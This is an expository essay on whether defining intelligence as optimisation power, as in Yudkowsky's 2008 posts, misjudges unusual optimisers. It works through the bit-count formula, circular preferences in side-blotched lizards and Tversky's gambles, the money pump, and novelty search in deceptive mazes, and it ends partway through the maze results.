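# Does defining intelligence by its effect on the future leave out unusual optimisers?

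## The definition and the objection that it leaves some minds out

Agent foundations is the branch of AI alignment research that looks for a general mathematical account of what it is for an agent to have goals, hold beliefs and make choices. Such an account needs a way to tell agents from other things, and strong agents from weak ones. One influential proposal looks only at a system's effects. It treats intelligence as the power to constrain the future by bringing about states of the world that would otherwise be improbable and that rank high in the system's preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out this proposal in a series of blog posts in 2008, and much of the later writing on agents and optimisation starts from them.

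Some of his readers immediately objected that the proposal describes creatures who form a plan and carry it out, which is roughly how people like to see themselves, and that it misses or misjudges effective systems that work differently.

### Where the definition comes from

Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, traces the idea to a science-fiction story he never finished. In 2002 he had been comparing natural selection with human intelligence. With only two examples, he saw a contrast between blind selection, which has to play everything out in reality, and people, who look ahead and simulate. The story gave him a third example, a physical effect that involved neither thought nor evolution but constrained which outcomes could occur. If C had to happen, so did the B that leads to C and the A that leads to B. He then looked for what all three examples had in common and settled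 on a process that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

The story's device resembles the "outcome pump" in another Yudkowsky essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. The pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If you connect its sensors to a coin, specify heads and toss the coin, you will see heads. If you specify thirty heads in a row, you will see that too. Yudkowsky later added a note to the essay insisting that the pump is not an AI. It is a useful example here because it has no beliefs or wants, yet it reliably produces results that chance would almost never produce.

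Yudkowsky wanted a description that covers pumps because he regards a goal as a mentalistic object. When people imagine a goal, he argues, they also imagine somebody who wants it, and start asking whether the goal is wise or whether a machine will come to realise that its makers meant something else. People don't ask these questions about the pump. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, another of the 2008 posts, he goes through 71 definitions compiled by the machine-learning researcher Shane Legg and complains that the ones from dictionaries and psychologists are black boxes with human parts inside. The objection is therefore that his definition has the fault he designed it to avoid.

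His view has changed little since. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a companion page to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket motor and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but both count as engines because they turn another form of energy into motion. Likewise, anything that does the work of intelligence counts as an intelligence, and the page divides that work into predicting the world and steering it. A stock market predicts share prices and a chess program steers a board towards checkmate, though neither resembles a brain.

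### Optimisation power

The measure appears in *Optimization* (2008), which opens with the example of a Toyota Corolla. The car contains something like 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms make a vehicle, and most of those that do make a worse one than the Corolla. Its designers therefore hit a very small target in a very large space, and one can, in principle, calculate the size of the target relative to the space.

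Take the set of states that the world could be in when the result is judged, and call it Ω. Take a baseline P₀, the probabilities of those states if the system had not been optimising. Take a preference ordering, a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. Observe the outcome *o* that the system reached, collect every outcome that ranks at least as high, and add up their baseline probabilities. Optimisation power is the base-2 logarithm of one over that sum:

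$$\mathrm{OP}(o) = \log_2 \frac{1}{P_0(\{x \in \Omega : x \succeq o\})}$$

Because the logarithm is base 2, the score is in bits, and each extra bit means a target half as probable. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the system reaches the third-best. Three outcomes are at least that good, so the baseline probability of doing at least as well is 3/1,024, and the score is log₂(1,024/3), or about 8.4 bits. The best outcome would score 10 bits, the 512th-best would score 1, and the worst would score 0, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

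A small score means little, because a system that picks blindly among the 1,024 outcomes will average about 1.4 bits through luck. A large score is better evidence of an optimiser. But a reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the fuller statement of the idea, pointed out that if we know in advance that any optimiser in the area would manage at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result counts against there being one, even though a score that high would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. To use the score as evidence, we also have to say what an optimiser would probably have achieved.

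The formula also ignores how much better one outcome is than another, because it uses only their rank. Yudkowsky allows for a richer version when one knows the system's utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. One can then score a plan by how few of the possible plans have an expected utility at least as high. This version requires more information about the system and a trustworthy set of probabilities.

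### Reaching high and narrowing down

Talk of constraining the future covers two ideas, and the 2008 posts slide between them. On the *ranking reading*, intelligence shows in reaching outcomes high in a preference ordering, and optimisation power is the score. On the *narrowing reading*, it shows in making the spread of possible futures smaller than the baseline, whichever futures are left. The phrase about squeezing suggests narrowing. Yudkowsky attaches no formula to it, but entropy is the standard measure of spread, so the obvious score is the fall in entropy:

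$$N = H(P_0) - H(P_1), \qquad H(P) = -\sum_{x} P(x)\log_2 P(x)$$

Here P₁ stands for the probabilities of the outcomes with the system at work. The two scores can come apart completely:

| What the system does | Ranking reading | Narrowing reading |
|---|---|---|
| Always reaches the third-best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes | 8.4 bits | 10 bits |
| Always reaches the worst of them | 0 bits | 10 bits |
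| Escapes a nearly certain bad outcome and lands at random on any of 1,023 others | 10 bits | about −10 bits |

In the last row, the baseline gives the bad outcome a probability of 1,023/1,024 and divides the remainder equally among the other outcomes, and the system has no preference among those others. When the system avoids the bad outcome, it does something that chance would do once in 1,024 tries, but it also makes the future far less predictable. A prisoner who breaks out of a cell does the same, because the prisoner could now be anywhere.

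I doubt that narrowing is the better choice for anyone who wants to avoid mental vocabulary, and physics also gives reason to doubt it. Narrowing seems better because it needs no preferences.

*Measuring Optimization Power* explains why preferences come back in through the choice of outcome space. If a switch decides whether the world survives and nobody knows its position, forcing it into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch. The second law of thermodynamics then requires a bit of entropy to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Someone who counts every physical variable therefore finds no narrowing, and finds one bit only by counting the switch alone. The reason to count only the switch is that somebody cares about it and nobody cares about the photon.

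### Power is not yet intelligence

An outcome pump set to make thirty coin flips land heads scores 30 bits of optimisation, but nobody would call it clever. The economist Robin Hanson raised a similar worry, that rich and powerful people also achieve things that were unlikely beforehand. Yudkowsky agreed that bits of optimisation in some arbitrary domain are not intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

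Efficiency means dividing optimisation power by the resources spent. Evolution built the butterfly, which no engineer can match, but it used a planet's worth of organisms and an enormous amount of time, so *Optimization* rates evolution as stupid by human standards. One commenter there noted that without such a division, exhaustive search usually comes out as the best method. A summary of *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, the post of 28 October 2008 that develops the point, gives a second possible divisor, the amount of earlier optimisation that went into making the system. Hanson objected that time, memory, tools and training are different kinds of input, and argued that economists would model output as a function of all of them instead of dividing by a single quantity called "resources". Yudkowsky answered that output is just as awkward to measure when it consists of a hypothesis or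 a drug design. They did not settle the question, and efficiency remains the vaguer half of the definition.

"Cross-domain" asks for success at many sorts of task, which a chess program lacks. The best-known formal treatment of breadth is a different definition, by Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who collected experts' informal definitions of human intelligence, extracted the essential features and turned them into mathematics. In words, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

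$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where E is a set of computable environments, V is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ, so that simple environments weigh most. The LessWrong Wiki treats this as a relative of efficient cross-domain optimisation, and the family likeness is real. But here the environment hands out the reward, so no one has to work out what the agent prefers, and no one has to say what would have happened without it. The price is that an agent indifferent to the reward scores badly however well it pursues something else. Nor does the sum contain any charge for resources, and no program can compute K in general.

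### What a score needs

Someone has to supply five things besides the system itself before it can be given a score in bits, so the score, unlike the mass of a stone, is not a property of the system alone.

- An outcome space. A commenter who wrote as Roko objected under *Optimization* that this presumes a fixed list of possible states, whereas a growing intelligence revises its idea of what states there are. Yudkowsky replied that people who drill for geothermal energy to light their homes are steering to the same place as the candle-makers, through parts of reality that the candle-makers never suspected. This works if the old description of the target still makes sense in the new picture of the world, and he set aside the cases where it does not.
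- A time of judgement. A chess program has won at move forty. By the next morning a cleaner has put the pieces back in the box, and an outcome space of chessboards at nine o'clock shows no trace of the win.
- A baseline. People tend to take ordinary human competence as theirs, so that an obvious solution earns nothing even if a chimpanzee could never find it. Yudkowsky thinks that this is one reason why so many people in 2008 saw no progress in AI. Against a baseline of random noise, the same programs scored well.
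- A preference ordering. Where nobody knows it, an observer has to infer it from behaviour, and the inference pays only if it shortens the description of what the system does. Some systems also have preferences that run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and these supply no ordering to use.
- A system boundary. With a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, one commenter thought that he might manage a motor vehicle; on a desert island, perhaps a litter. Yudkowsky said that this was why he spoke of optimisation *processes*. A nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, and the bits belong to the whole lot of them.

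In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found problems with several parts of the measure. It counts what a system achieves rather than what it could achieve in other circumstances, so an idiot king outscores a brilliant peasant. Armstrong did not regard this as a drawback, because he wanted to know how powerful systems actually are. He was less happy with how the measure handles goals of different difficulty. A system that wants to write a brilliant sonnet, and does, outscores an otherwise identical system that wants to write the sonnet in the Andromeda galaxy and cannot get there, though the second system may well be more dangerous.

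An agent's score depends on the size of the outcome space in a way that seems plainly wrong. Armstrong, building on a point by Tim Tyler, imagines an agent that must print a non-negative whole number and prefers smaller ones. It prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, there are 10<sup>10</sup> possible numbers and the agent scores about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it scores about 66 bits for the same output.

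He also showed that optimisation power is not an entropy, although scores for independent tasks add up in both, so that a one-in-four success and a one-in-eight success make 2 + 3 = 5 bits. The two differ when results are uncertain. With eight equally likely outcomes, X₀ to X₇, where X₇ is the best, X₇ scores 3 bits and X₄ scores 1. For an even chance of X₇ or X₄, the entropy rule would average the two scores and add a bit for the uncertainty. This gives 3 bits, which wrongly rates the gamble as highly as certainty of X₇. Plain averaging gives 2 bits, the score of X₆, but this fails too. If the utility of X₇ is raised to ten trillion, the gamble becomes far better than X₆, yet no score changes because the ranking is the same. Commenters suggested ranking gambles by expected utility, which may well work but requires a utility function, whereas the original measure needs only an ordering.

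Armstrong's deepest worry is about the baseline. The outcomes are complete states of the world, so each one includes whether the system exists. The baseline describes worlds without the system, but the result is a world with it. To say that the system reached an outcome that had a one-in-eight chance beforehand, one must match worlds that contain the system with worlds that don't, and treat them as otherwise the same. Some of the matches are odd, because the system may never have allowed a world in which it exists but gets nothing it wants. Armstrong concluded that the measure needs some coarse-graining, a rule for ignoring certain differences between worlds, but he did not have such a rule.

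### The objection

None of this shows that the definition leaves out any minds. Roko came closer to showing it in September 2008, when he commented on *My Naturalistic Awakening* that not every configuration of matter worthy of the name "mind" is an optimisation process, and gave his own mind as an example. Legg replied that he would say the opposite, that not all optimisation processes deserve to be called minds, and that Roko's mind surely did try to direct the future into regions that Roko preferred.

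Roko granted this. He said that any intelligent agent sometimes acts to bring about a certain kind of future, but that it does not follow that the agent has a utility function and maximises it. He gave the example of a toy world with two states, A and B. A program that outputs A and stops maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to A and 0 to B, but a program that alternates between A and B for ever does not maximise any function of that sort. Legg asked why one could not assign 1 to the alternating history and 0 to everything else. Roko replied that the claim becomes trivial if utilities are assigned to whole histories, because any behaviour then maximises some function.

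The dispute is mainly about whether to rank end states or whole trajectories. Some agents do not fit a definition that ranks only end states. Ranking trajectories, the sequences of states and actions, makes everything fit, but the definition is then uninformative unless some further rule limits which rankings are allowed. Roko's argument has less force against optimisation power than against utility maximisation, his main target, because the measure needs only an ordering. A muddled creature that is nowhere near maximising anything can still score hundreds of bits. Yudkowsky conceded that not all minds are good optimisers and that humans in particular are "hacks", but he did not think this undermined the insight.

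A blunter version appeared in a 2012 comment thread on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of these posts, in an argument over whether to say "really powerful optimization process" in place of "artificial intelligence". One participant objected that "a process which modifies its environment to achieve a pre-determined result" fairly describes the AIs that people fear, but hardly anything that people ordinarily call intelligent. The participant argued that neither evolution nor mankind has a pre-determined result, and that programs that design circuits or aircraft wings do not act on the outside world. World-steering optimisers would then be a tiny subset of intelligences. The participant preferred to define intelligence as the ability to solve problems, by picking a good course of action out of a vast number where no quick method exists.

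The critic's opponent replied that he had not been defining intelligence. He used "optimiser" for a wider class. He was fairly confident that this class contained all intelligences, but it also contained things that are not artificial, not frightening and perhaps not intelligent. He then asked what observable behaviour would count as evidence of intelligence. The critic returned to problem-solving and warned that strong optimisation might equally come from a thermostat with a big heater. They did not reach agreement.

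The critic overstated his case. Yudkowsky's measure accepts an *implicit* ordering of outcomes, so nobody needs to have chosen a result in advance, and he designed it with evolution in mind. But the reply does not settle the objection, because it assumes that every intelligence is an optimiser, which was the point in dispute.

How much an omission matters depends on whether the thing left out should count as intelligent. Wolfram, in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, holds that the swirling patterns of the atmosphere carry out computations as sophisticated as those of human minds, and is willing to call them alien intelligence. A definition by effects leaves out the weather, and most people will feel that it should. Leaving out unusual optimisers would be more serious. These are systems that search, select or solve effectively but do not behave like a human pursuing a stable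 goal. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a related objection to the assumption that all intelligent beings fall somewhere on a single scale from less to more intelligent. Optimisation power, measured in bits, is such a scale. But a single scale might include every unusual optimiser and still rank them badly, so either objection could hold without the other.

### Three ways to fail a case

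The objection that the definition "leaves out" some minds is too vague to test, because the definition can fail for a system in at least three ways, which need different fixes.

A score may be impossible to compute because something the calculation needs does not exist, as when preferences are circular. A score that exists but is too hard to work out is a different case, and it is no objection to the definition. Yudkowsky says that exact figures are out of reach for most real problems, and he compares the measure to exact Bayesian updating, an ideal that people approximate.

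The score can also be zero, or no better than the bit or so expected from luck, even though the system is plainly doing something well. For example, a caretaker might want a building to stay exactly as it is during a week when nothing would have happened to it anyway. The caretaker's top-ranked outcome occurs, but it was already almost certain under the baseline, so the score is close to zero bits. Sometimes a zero is correct. It counts against the definition only if there is independent reason to think the system was exercising some ability.

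The remaining possibility is that the definition gives a plausible score that measures the wrong thing. The agent with the twenty-digit printer did only what the agent with the ten-digit printer did, but its score is twice as high. This failure is the easiest to overlook because the arithmetic contains no sign of it. We can notice that the number of bits is wrong only if we have some other way to judge how capable a system is.

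## Side-blotched lizards and preferences that run in a circle

Near the end of *Optimization*, Yudkowsky described one kind of system that his measure cannot score. Alleles, the rival versions of a gene, can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. He concluded that nobody can interpret such a system as optimising while it goes round this cycle. He wrote that "churning through preference cycles is stupid", except when the states along the way are highly valuable in themselves.

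To score an outcome, we have to collect every outcome that ranks at least as high. Suppose A, B and C are equally likely, and C ranks above A, B above C, and A above B. If we count only the outcome itself and whatever beats it directly, each set has two members and all three outcomes score log₂(3/2), or about 0.6 bits. If we also count whatever beats it indirectly, each set contains all three outcomes and they all score 0. Either way, A, B and C get the same score, so we can't tell from it which one the system reached.

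### Three kinds of male

The best-known natural example of such a circle comes from the side-blotched lizards of Merced County, California. Males have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour goes with a different mating strategy. Orange males are very aggressive and hold large territories, while blue males hold smaller ones. Yellow males hold no territory, look like receptive females, and sneak into other males' territories to mate. According to The New York Times (2026), an orange male guards as many as six females, while a blue male guards one or two and joins other blue males in fighting off orange ones.

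An orange male can take females from a blue neighbour by force, but he has too much ground to watch and can't keep yellow males out. A blue male can watch his small patch and chase yellow males off. So orange beats blue, blue beats yellow, and yellow beats orange.

Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively followed the males on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop from 1990 to 1995. *An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (Hilbe, 2025) reproduces part of their 1996 paper, which covers between 62 and 127 males a year from 1991 on. Blue males were common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995. The effects of neighbours fitted the circle. In 1992, each orange neighbour reduced the number of females a blue male had sole access to by 0.11 on average, but increased the number for a yellow male by 0.23. Each yellow neighbour gave a blue male shared access to 0.25 more females.

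Those years cover only one full cycle, which is weak evidence that the cycle repeats. Later records of the same population run to 2013 and show oscillations of four to five years.

### Loops and spirals

Biologists model such contests with the replicator equation, in which a type's share of the population grows when the type does better than average and shrinks when it does worse. Let *o*, *b* and *y* be the shares of orange, blue and yellow, which add up to 1. In the zero-sum version of the game, a male gains 1 from meeting the type he beats, loses 1 from meeting the type that beats him, and gets 0 from his own type. An orange male's average payoff is then *b* − *y*. One male's gain is always another's loss, so the average over the whole population is 0, and the equations are

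$$\frac{do}{dt} = o(b-y), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = b(y-o), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = y(o-b)$$

Now consider the product of the three shares. Its logarithm changes at a rate equal to the sum of the three growth rates:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(oby) = (b-y)+(y-o)+(o-b) = 0$$

So the product of the three shares never changes. A population that starts at 40% orange, 30% blue and 30% yellow has a product of 0.036, and its orange share swings between about 27% and 40%. One that starts at 80%, 10% and 10% has a product of 0.008, and its orange share swings between about 3% and 80%. Each population goes round its own closed loop, and the two never converge because their products stay different.

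Other payoffs break the loops. Let a win bring *w* and a loss cost *l*, with 0 still the payoff from one's own type. A little algebra gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(oby) = (w-l)\,[\,1-3(ob+by+yo)\,]$$

The bracket is zero when the three types are equally common and positive everywhere else. If males gain more from a win than they lose from a defeat, the product rises and the population spirals in towards equal shares. If they lose more, the product falls and the population spirals out. It becomes nearly all orange, then nearly all yellow, then nearly all blue, with wider swings each time. In any finite population, one type eventually dies out. If yellow goes first, nothing checks the orange males, and they soon eliminate blue.

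The closed loops therefore occur only under exact conditions. Most of these lizards live for only one breeding season, and even the zero-sum game spirals outwards when generations are separate. Each generation multiplies the three shares by factors that average 1. Unless those factors are all equal, their product is less than 1, so the product of the shares falls.

### Scoring the lizards

We can score the variants on the narrowing reading by dividing the possible mixes into 1,024 cells of equal size, each equally likely at the start. For the baseline, we assume throat colour has no effect on breeding, so each mix stays the same.

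| Payoffs | Path of the mix | Ranking reading, with the three types as outcomes | Narrowing reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A win brings as much as a loss costs | Closed loop | No score | 0 bits |
| A win brings more | Inward, to equal shares | No score | Up to 10 bits |
| A loss costs more | Outward, until one type is left | No score | About 8.4 bits |

The zero in the first row is exact because the zero-sum equations preserve area. A patch of starting mixes stretches and shears as it goes round but never shrinks. In the last row, each type is the sole survivor a third of the time, which leaves three possible outcomes out of 1,024.

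On the narrowing reading, then, wiping out two of the three types scores almost as high as preserving all three. The result also depends on when we judge it. In a finite population, chance alone will eventually leave a single colour, even if colour makes no difference. After long enough, the baseline therefore has only three likely outcomes and an entropy of about 1.6 bits, and the outward spiral scores zero. A population that keeps all three colours, with a mix that wanders evenly over eight cells, has an entropy of 3 bits and scores about −1.4, even though it maintains the diversity that biologists wanted to explain.

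The ranking reading does better than the table suggests, because an observer can rank whole mixes instead of colours. If the mixes are ranked by the product *oby*, a population that spirals inwards rises at every step and ends at the top, scoring 10 bits, although the three colours still beat one another in a circle. No such ranking exists for a population on a closed loop, because it returns to the mix it left and so cannot have risen at every step, and only in this case does Yudkowsky's exclusion hold fully.

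The mix of colours among the real lizards seems to spiral inward towards a moving centre. Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, estimated the payoffs from yearly counts in the original population and three experimental ones. They had started the experimental populations in 1999 by stocking three other outcrops with the offspring of laboratory crosses, each in a different mix. "Orange World" began with 52% orange, 16% blue and 32% yellow, and "Yellow World" with 26%, 18% and 56%. In the zero-sum game, these two would have followed nearly the same loop for ever, since multiplying the three starting shares gives almost the same product for each.

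The estimates instead implied that each type did worst where its own kind was common, which pulls the population towards a central mix. With temperature and population density at their averages, even a lopsided mix would settle near 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow within five to eight years. But hot and cool summers shift that centre, in some years so far that one colour is at risk of dying out locally. The four populations nonetheless became roughly synchronised within ten generations. Friedman and colleagues attribute this to the climate, which pushed all four in the same direction. Some of the bits by which the spread narrowed therefore came from the weather.

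Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, complicate the example further. They found two versions of a stretch of DNA near a single gene, rather than three alleles. All 44 orange males they tested had two copies of the orange version, and 42 of 45 blue males had at least one copy of the blue version. Most yellow males had the blue version too, and no third version set them apart. The proposed explanation is that a male with a blue copy turns blue if he wins a territory and yellow if he does not.

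The three strategies still beat one another in a circle, although two alleles can't do so. Over a wide range of conditions, either allele can spread when it is rare, so which one does better depends on the current mix. The two-allele model also kept its alleles longer in simulated populations of 100 lizards. With 40% of the males who carried a blue copy turning yellow, it lost an allele within 1,000 generations in 3% of trials, compared with 91% for the three-allele model.

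### Gambles that beat one another

Lara Foster, a commenter on *Optimization*, thought that the exclusion would also apply to people. She wrote that schoolgirls asked to rank boys would prefer Billy to Joey, Joey to Micky, and Micky to Billy. If people often have circular preferences like these, then by Yudkowsky's rule they are often not optimising. Another commenter asked her for a really solid example.

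Psychology had one long before. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to produce preferences that run in a circle. Gamble *a* gave a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, down to gamble *e*, with an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The cards gave the prize in figures but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles and the better chance when comparing gambles far apart.

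He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed this tendency. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between every pair 20 times. Six of the eight chose in a circle, and for five of them the departure from any consistent order was statistically significant. One student chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but chose *a* over *e* only 15% of the time.

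In a second experiment, Tversky picked 15 of 36 students in a similar way and had them choose between imaginary college applicants. About 31% of their triples were circular, compared with the 20% he would have expected from people with consistent preferences and some random error. None of the students had noticed that their choices were circular, and a few firmly denied it and asked to see his records.

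Tversky selected his subjects and tuned the gambles, so his results show that circular preferences can occur but give little evidence of how common they are. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) explain in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that even the claim that they can occur stayed controversial, because Tversky's statistics did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fitted the family of rules that Tversky had relied on.

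Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, had more success with lotteries of another design, for which a circle could be the most common pattern. The design drew on a known paradox about which of two lotteries is likelier to pay more. For example, one lottery might pay $2, $4 or $9 with equal chances, a second $1, $6 or $8, and a third $3, $5 or $7. All three pay $5 on average, but the first has a five in nine chance of paying more than the second, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. Anyone who always picks the likelier winner of a pair will go round in a circle, much as the lizards do, without misjudging the odds.

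### The money pump

The standard argument that circular preferences are irrational is the money pump. Suppose Tversky's student really prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, *c* to *d*, *d* to *e*, and *e* to *a*, and now holds *e*.

1. A trader offers *d* in exchange for *e* and one cent. The student prefers *d* and accepts.
2. The trader offers *c* for *d*, then *b* for *c*, then *a* for *b*, at a cent each time. The student accepts all three.
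3. The trader offers *e* for *a* and one more cent. The student prefers *e* and accepts.
4. The student now holds *e* again and is five cents poorer. Nothing about the student's preferences has changed, so the trader starts again.

The argument assumes that the student will pay for every preference, that the preferences stay the same, that the student accepts each offer without considering later ones, and that somebody is there to make the offers. Tversky called transitivity one of the most compelling principles of rational behaviour, yet he doubted that circular choice is necessarily irrational. Comparing options one feature at a time saves effort and usually leads to a choice close to what the person wants. When his students chose between neighbouring gambles, this shortcut cost them only 6 to 12 cents in expected winnings. Tversky designed his experiments to exploit the shortcut, which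 is unusual among the situations people face.

The argument doesn't apply to the lizards. There is no trader, and in the zero-sum game the average payoff is the same at every point on the loop. The population therefore loses nothing over a full turn, so the cycle doesn't involve the waste that Yudkowsky's word "stupid" suggests.

### Security and adventure

When asked for an example, Foster described a man who lives on the street and finds his food and shelter day by day. He comes to want security, takes a job and works for years. Once he is rich and secure, he gets bored and wants the uncertain life back. She wrote his preferences as a circle in which being secure beats working for security, which beats being insecure, which beats being secure.

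Another commenter replied that the man's preferences don't really run in a circle, because he makes these judgements at different times and in different circumstances, such as when he has more money or is more tired. Someone else on the thread imagined a jailer who offers a prisoner food, water or a good book every few hours, where a sensible prisoner wouldn't pick the same thing each time.

This reply is right about Foster's man. Security after ten hard years and security after ten dull ones are different outcomes, and he never compares all the options from one position. He also gets years of comfort and then years of freedom, whereas the student in the money pump loses cents and gets nothing in return. One commenter's test was whether going round the circle leaves a person worse off than staying still, and it isn't clear that it does for this man.

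Changing tastes can't explain the choices of Tversky's students, because they made all their comparisons in the same sessions, many times over and in random order. Tversky noted that people can easily use this explanation to hide a real circle. For example, a man who plans to buy the basic model of a car for $2,089 accepts one small extra after another until the price is $2,593. He then finds that he would rather have the basic model, but he can always say that his tastes changed in the showroom.

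If any difference in circumstances counts, no preferences will ever be circular, since holding *e* after five trades differs from holding *e* before them. Ranking whole trajectories has the same problem, because any behaviour can come out as preferred. Yudkowsky's own test for attributing preferences limits this by requiring that they shorten the description of what the system does. A separate preference for every step of the student's trades would fail that test and predict nothing. "He wants whichever he has gone longest without" is a short rule that predicts the man's next move, and "The colour that spreads is the one that beats whichever is common now" does the same for the lizards.

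### What is left of the exclusion

If a system's preferences form a real circle, with every comparison made from the same position, it gets no credit for moving round it. Yudkowsky also denied that the system is optimising at all while it goes round, but his measure does not require this. Provided that the system can compare any two outcomes, we can treat those within a circle as tied and put the tied groups in an ordinary ranking. If three of 1,024 equally likely outcomes beat one another in a circle, and each of them beats the other 1,021, then a system that reaches any of the three scores log₂(1,024/3), or 8.4 bits, and keeps that score as it moves among them.

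Tversky's students presumably preferred any of his gambles to going home with nothing, so they could score well for getting any gamble. Similarly, a circle among throat colours does not lower natural selection's score for the lizards' eyes and legs. The score drops to zero for every outcome only if the circle includes them all.

That zero could still hide an ability. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors well against a predictable opponent keeps switching moves, so an observer who ranks the moves will find a circle and no skill. Ranking the results instead would show that the player nearly always wins. The mistake is to treat "beats" as if it meant "is preferred to", which is easy to do with the example of the three alleles. In the zero-sum lizard game, however, the population has no opponent outside itself. Each year the mix shifts towards whatever does well against the present mix. Because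 every gain for one colour is a loss for another, the average never rises, so zero is the correct score for that population.

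## Novelty search and other searchers without a target

Every mix of side-blotched lizards is a mix of three known colours, so an observer can list the possible outcomes in advance. Roko's objection to a fixed list of states concerns processes whose outcomes nobody can list this way. A car designer, he wrote, already has concepts for everything that matters about a good car, but people who hope for minds far beyond their own have no concepts for what those minds would value. Roko suggested the name "vari-optimization" for a process that changes its concepts while it searches.

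Yudkowsky's answer about candle-makers and geothermal drilling was that new concepts give new paths to the same goals. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, fits that answer well. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised researchers, quotes David Silver of DeepMind, who recalled that during 40 days of training the program rediscovered corner patterns that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them for patterns of its own. Top players now study the program's patterns. The program's strategies changed during training, but the definition of winning stayed the same, so one preference ordering covers the whole run.

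Roko, however, was talking about ends. He wanted to experience kinds of value that his present self could not imagine. He thought a future built by optimisation would look like Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where advanced technology satisfies existing human desires many times over and nothing really new happens. The geothermal example doesn't answer this, because the drillers still want light.

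The measure requires less than Roko thought. Someone has to describe and rank the outcomes, but that person needn't be the searcher and can do it after the search. However, an observer who has already seen the result can rank it first, which would give any improbable result a high score. A search for states that nobody has described can still pass Yudkowsky's test of helping to predict behaviour if it follows a short rule, such as "prefer whatever differs most from everything tried so far", which at least one well-known algorithm uses.

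### How novelty search works

In evolutionary computation, a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats. The score, called fitness, usually measures how close a candidate comes to an objective. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that fitness often leads a search into a dead end. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when you pull. To get out, you have to push your fingers further in, which looks like the opposite of progress. They call a problem deceptive when a search that follows fitness is unlikely to solve it in a reasonable time.

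Their alternative, novelty search, leaves fitness out altogether:

1. The researcher decides what counts as a behaviour. For a robot in a maze, it might be the place where the robot stops.
2. The program runs every candidate and records its behaviour.
3. It compares each behaviour with those of the current population and with an archive of earlier ones, and gives the candidate a novelty score.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the behaviour goes into the archive.
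5. The candidates with the highest scores reproduce, with small changes, and the program returns to step 2.

The novelty score is the average distance from a behaviour *x* to its *k* nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μ<sub>k</sub>:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Lehman and Stanley set *k* to 15 and, in the maze, squared the distances. With *k* at 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours had stopped 1, 2 and 3 units away would score (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7, while one whose neighbours had stopped 10, 11 and 12 units away would score about 122. The archive keeps a place familiar after the robots that found it have died out, which discourages the population from drifting back there. The program checks each robot against the goal only to determine when to stop.

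### The deceptive maze

The robot had six sensors for the distance to the walls and four that showed the rough direction of the goal. The evolutionary program changed the small neural network that controlled the robot. Lehman and Stanley ran the same program with three kinds of score. One was higher the nearer the robot stopped to the goal, one was the novelty score, and one was random. A robot that stopped within five units of the goal counted as solving the maze.

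The experiments used a medium maze and a hard one. Both had dead ends that led towards the goal, but in the hard maze the population had to pass through much worse fitness scores before it could find the way out. A third experiment used the hard maze with two of its outer walls removed.

| Maze | Runs solved with novelty | Runs solved with fitness | Runs solved with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
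| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tried |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 robots on average, while fitness-based search needed 56,334. On the hard maze, fitness-based search did no better than random selection, even though it used the same robots, networks and settings as novelty search.

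In the last row, the walls were gone, so a robot could stop somewhere new just by driving across the empty ground at a slightly different angle, which taught it nothing about mazes. In the enclosed maze, the robots soon ran out of easy places to stop, and then they could reach somewhere new only by getting round a wall.

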